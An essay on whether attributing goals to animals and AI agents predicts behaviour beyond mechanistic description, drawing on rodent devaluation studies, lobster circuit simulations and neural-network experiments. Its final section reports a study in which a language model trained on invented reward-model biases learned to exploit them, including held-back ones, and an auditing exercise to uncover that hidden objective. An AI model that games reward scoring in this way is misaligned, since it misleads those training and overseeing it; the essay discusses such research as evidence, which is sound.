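Eliminativists can cite experiments in which damage to a small part of the brain changed the outcome of the test. Much of this research concerns the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. According to the review *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, animals with damage to the outer upper part of the striatum, the dorsolateral striatum, don't form habits and remain sensitive to devaluation throughout training. They need the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum to learn and perform goal-directed actions. We could not have predicted these effects from knowing what the animals wanted.

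*Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* describes an experiment in which each mouse learned to press a lever in two settings. In one, the reward depended on the number of presses, and in the other on how much time had passed. After the mice had eaten their fill of the reward, intact mice pressed less in the first setting but not in the second, although the statistical evidence for this difference was borderline. Mice with damage to part of the premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, kept pressing in both. They had eaten about as much beforehand as the intact mice, so the damage did not seem to have affected their appetite, but it had stopped their pressing from depending on how much they wanted the reward.

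A mouse can also seem to want something and not want it at the same time. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* reports that mice kept pressing a lever for devalued food after long training, while their licking and their checking of the food tray remained sensitive to the food's value. If we ask whether the mouse as a whole was still seeking the food, neither answer fits all three behaviours. An eliminativist can say that we should describe the separate processes that control each behaviour instead of looking for a goal that belongs to the whole mouse.

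Her opponent can reply that conflicts like this are familiar in people. Suppose John means to drive to the supermarket on a Saturday but turns towards his office, as he does every weekday. Habit explains the turn, but we call it a slip because he was trying to go somewhere else. Likewise, the mouse's pressing for spoiled food is puzzling only because it otherwise treats the food as spoiled. This reply defends the concept of a goal, but her opponent must then admit that a goal may govern only some of what an animal does.

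The brain regions cannot straightforwardly replace the psychological concepts either. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, rats were on average insensitive to devaluation after both early and extended training. Individual rats differed, but activity in the two parts of the striatum explained little of the difference. A researcher who replaced "pressing for the food" with a measure of this activity would have predicted the rats' behaviour poorly.

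Still, the lesion studies help researchers distinguish processes that they cannot tell apart from behaviour alone. De Wit and colleagues point out that someone who keeps responding for a devalued reward may have a strong habit or weak control over her habits. The devaluation test gives the same result in both cases, so researchers who want to know which it is have to look at the brain or find a different test.

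### The trouble with repeating the result in people

If habits replace goals as training goes on, the same should happen in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 volunteers to press keys for snacks, some for one day and others for three. The volunteers then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

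De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times to produce such an effect. In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks by pressing foot pedals. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and checked whether the students still pressed the pedal for that side. Longer practice made no difference. In another experiment, modelled on Tricomi's, people who trained for one day made about 2,100 responses on average and those who trained for three days made about 11,400, but devaluation affected both groups equally.

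Most later experiments have had similar results. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found no effect of repetition, and notes that experimenters have sometimes failed to reproduce the effect in animals too. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used the other standard test for habits, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it. That test did not detect habits in people either.

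Eva Pool and colleagues and, separately, Rani Gera and colleagues also tried to repeat Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of training. But most of their participants barely changed their behaviour after devaluation, even with only one day's practice. Both teams suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, proposed that these people were still pressing because they wanted the food. Participants knew that they could take their snacks home, so being full was no reason to stop earning them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead, and devalued one of the two rewards by turning it into a loss. They measured each person's sensitivity by comparing how their responses to the two rewards changed:

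Sensitivity = (change in responding for the valued reward) − (change in responding for the devalued reward)

Suppose someone presses three times a second for each reward before one is devalued. Afterwards she presses 2.8 times a second for the valued reward and 0.5 times for the devalued one. Her sensitivity is −0.2 − (−2.5) = 2.3. Someone who slowed to 2.8 for both would score 0, as we would expect if a habit controlled her pressing.

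Of the 107 people in the analysis, 71 fell into a clearly sensitive group. The other 36 were less sensitive, though most still adjusted somewhat. If anything, longer training made people less habitual, since 24 of the 55 people with one day's training were in the less sensitive group, compared with 12 of the 52 with three days' training. People who still rated the devalued reward as pleasant changed their behaviour less. The correlation was modest, at 0.32, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found weaker ones of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed data from Pool's and Gera's teams.

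Opponents of eliminativism can use this as an example. Researchers had counted key presses and attributed them to habit, partly because they assumed that nobody wanted the food any more. Participants' ratings of how much they liked the food suggested that they still wanted it. But the ratings predicted the pressing only weakly, so wanting is at most part of the explanation. An eliminativist can also treat a rating as one more response for a mechanism to explain.

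She can also point to an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, which Vázquez-Millán and colleagues discuss. People learned which response went with each of four stimuli, and the experimenters then changed the correct response for two of them. Those who had practised for four days made more habitual errors than those who had practised for one session, but only when they had to respond very quickly. They presumably wanted the same thing at either speed. To predict the errors, we need to know that a practised response is ready sooner than a considered one, which is a fact about processes inside the person.

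### Many circuits with the same rhythm

Opponents of eliminativism often appeal to cases in which different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. If animals that behave the same way have different mechanisms, a description of one animal's mechanism will not apply to the next. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how much the mechanism could vary in a small circuit that lobsters and crabs use to move food through the stomach. The circuit's neurons fire in bursts, in a repeating three-phase sequence called the pyloric rhythm.

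Prinz and colleagues simulated a simplified circuit of three neurons, a pacemaker and two followers, connected by seven inhibitory synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of one follower and six of the other, which makes 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could each have five different strengths and the other three could each have six, which makes 135,000 combinations. The strengths ranged from no connection to one that almost fixed the receiving neuron's voltage while it was active. They simulated all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

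They first looked for circuits in which the neurons fired in the right order. Then they applied a stricter standard based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of a cycle and of each burst, and required each feature to fall within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters.

| Circuits | Number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
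| All simulated circuits | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Correct firing order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a rhythm that met the stricter standard. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the range, as long as the rest of the circuit compensated. The seventh, from the first follower to the second, had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. Two circuits with almost the same rhythm differed at least threefold in every property that Prinz and colleagues compared.

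These were simulations, and *Models Wagging the Dog*, by Nowotny and Rabinovich, questions whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. But Goaillard et al. (2009) cite experiments in which electrical currents and synaptic strengths differed several-fold between real neurons of the same type. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) tested experimentally how synapses can make up for differences between neurons in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*.

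Someone who knew every synaptic strength in one lobster would be wrong to expect the same values in another. It would be safer to predict that the second lobster produces the pyloric rhythm. Prinz and colleagues suggest that the animal may regulate the performance of the whole network more tightly than the properties of its parts.

But the pyloric rhythm is produced by a circuit in the stomach, which does not seek or avoid anything. Someone who rejects the concept of an agent can still use the concept of a pyloric rhythm, just as they can use the concept of an adder in a microprocessor. The survey supports using higher-level descriptions as well as descriptions of individual synapses, but it does not settle whether we ever need descriptions of agents. It also shows how much the parts matter, since most of the circuits failed to produce the pyloric rhythm, and some with identical synapses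 produced quite different rhythms because their neurons differed.

### When a higher-level variable is enough

We can state exactly when it is safe to ignore the details. Let L be the complete state of the parts, and let H be a higher-level variable whose value depends on L. For example, L might be the strengths of all the synapses and the properties of all the neurons, and H the rhythm they produce. Let E be the effect we want to explain. Then H is sufficient for E if:

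P(E = e | do(L = l₁)) = P(E = e | do(L = l₂)) whenever H(l₁) = H(l₂)

P(E = e | …) is the probability that the effect has the value e, and do(L = l₁) means that someone sets the parts to the state l₁ rather than finding them in it. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) uses the same notation for experiments on artificial agents. Two states of the parts that have the same higher-level value, H, must make the effect equally likely. For H to be a relevant cause, at least some states with different values of H must also lead to different probabilities. The philosopher James Woodward calls the remaining details conditionally irrelevant when both conditions hold.

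A simple example is the nerve cell that fires whenever at least three of its five inputs are active. Here H is the number of active inputs.

Whether a variable is sufficient depends on the effect being predicted. If the lobster's stomach muscles respond only to the rhythm, then the rhythm is sufficient to predict how the stomach moves. It is probably not sufficient to predict what happens when a drug blocks one of the synapses, because two circuits with the same rhythm may rely on that synapse to very different degrees, and one might keep running while the other stopped.

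For devaluation, let E be how often a rat presses the lever, L the state of its brain, and H whether it values the pellets. Experimenters can lower the value by making the rat ill or by letting it eat its fill, which presumably leave its brain in different states. The following numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the classic experiments:

| What happened before the test | Does the rat value the pellets? | Presses after short training | Presses after long training |
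|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| Pellets made the rat ill | No | 20 | 55 |
| The rat ate its fill of pellets | No | 20 | 55 |

After short training, rats that fell ill and rats that are full press equally often, so in these cases the value of the pellets is enough to predict how often they press. It is not enough once we include rats with long training, because rats that do not value the pellets may press 20 times or 55, depending on how long they were trained. We can fix this by letting H include the value of the pellets and the amount of training. But a premotor lesion would make some briefly trained rats press like rats with long training, so H would also have to include the state of the premotor connection.

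An eliminativist will say that with each exception, we replace more of an agent-level variable with a description of the mechanism. Her opponent can answer that most scientific variables are sufficient only within limits. We can predict a gas's volume from its temperature and pressure, until it condenses. Wanting may likewise be the right variable for an intact rat with moderate training, even if we need to know about its brain to say where that description stops working.

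A concept can easily meet the condition if we define it by the behavior it is supposed to predict. If we say that a rat values the pellets if and only if it presses for them, then value will always predict pressing. Experimenters avoid this by measuring value separately, for example by how much the rat eats.

The formula also answers an objection from DiFrisco and Gawne, who argued that nobody can change an organism as a whole without changing its parts. Every intervention here is on the parts, and we test whether the higher-level variable matters by comparing those that change its value with those that don't.

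However, this gives opponents of eliminativism only limited support. Because the state of the parts fixes the value of H, someone who knew the probability of E for every possible state of the parts could predict E at least as well as someone who knew only H, and more accurately wherever H is not quite sufficient. Adding a higher-level variable, whether about an agent or anything else, would not improve those predictions.

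Nobody has such knowledge of a rat, though, and a complete list would not by itself show that thousands of its entries agree because the rat wants the same thing in each. Someone who knows that wanting the pellets is enough to make the rat press can also make predictions about brain states nobody has examined. If researchers discover a third way of spoiling the pellets, she can expect pressing to fall after short training before anyone has traced the method's effect on the brain. This advantage goes beyond Dennett's point about brevity because it concerns cases that are not yet in the data.

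### Testing the goals of trained networks

Researchers can repeat such experiments on an artificial agent as often as they like and then inspect its parts. Training adjusts the connections in a neural network until it scores well, but as with Beer's agent, researchers cannot tell from a good score what the network is responding to.

Déletang and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, trained two agents to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. For agent A, the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side the pill was on. Agent B trained with every combination of floor and side. Both agents found the pill in about 99% of ordinary trials in which floor and pill matched. The researchers then set the pill's location and the type of floor independently:

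| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, floor matching as usual: chance of going left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill placed on the left regardless of the floor: chance of going left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Floor set to grass regardless of the pill: chance of going left | 0.996 | 0.515 |

Agent A was following the floor. An agent that did only this would go left on one type of floor and right on the other. If each type appears half the time, it would go left half the time wherever the pill is, which is close to what the researchers found. They established that agent B was looking for the pill and agent A was not, without examining the inside of either network.

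They also used goals to predict behaviour in new circumstances. Some agents preferred red pills and others green, and each faced two rooms, only one of which was open. After seeing an agent take a red pill in one room, the researchers calculated a 99% chance that it would have taken a red pill if the other room had been open instead. But they had assumed that there were only these two kinds of agent. Without such background knowledge, a single choice would have been compatible with many goals, as Okasha says of organisms.

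In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room, then tested it with the reward in different parts of the room. The agent collected the reward 99% of the time when it was in the south, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. The description "it seeks the reward" doesn't predict these differences. Knowing how the agent was trained helps to explain them, and a full account of the network would presumably explain them better.

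None of these experiments looked inside the agent. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied both the behavior and the internals of a network that steered a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese had always been in or near the top right corner, so the network might have learned to seek the cheese, the corner or both. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network seemed to have two goals, and which one it pursued depended on the maze.

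Both the straight-line distance to the cheese and the length of the path to it helped to predict the network's choice. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because a mouse that cannot walk through walls should care only about the path. It would surprise a mechanist less, since the network received the maze as an image, in which the cheese can look close even when the route to it is long.

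Mini, Turner and colleagues then found eleven channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By changing the numbers, they could sometimes send the mouse to a place with no cheese. Their control was partial because the network stored the information in several places and some destinations were harder to reach than others.

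Both sides can use this example. The researchers knew what to look for because they had already asked whether the mouse was seeking the cheese, and moving the cheese gave them evidence that it was. Once they had found the channels, they could predict what the mouse would do when the channels indicated a location where the cheese was not. In those cases, assuming that the mouse seeks the cheese led to the wrong prediction. A reductionist would say that the researchers had begun to discover what seeking the cheese is in this network.

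Later work has applied the same approach to more complicated behaviour. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They could use the network's internal activity to predict moves it had not yet made, and they could alter its plan by changing that activity.

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model that provides a better test of whether goals predict anything new. They gave it documents about 52 invented biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these biases but held some back. The model went on to exploit held-back biases as well.

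The behaviours had little in common apart from the claim that reward models would score them highly. They resemble the various places where John might go for milk in this respect. The description "it tries to do what reward models like" predicted the new behaviours, whereas separate descriptions of each trained behaviour would have given no reason to expect them.

An eliminativist can reply that the model had read about all 52 biases, so something in the network may connect them, and that a mechanist who found that connection could make the same prediction. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues also asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model, without revealing how they had trained it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data.
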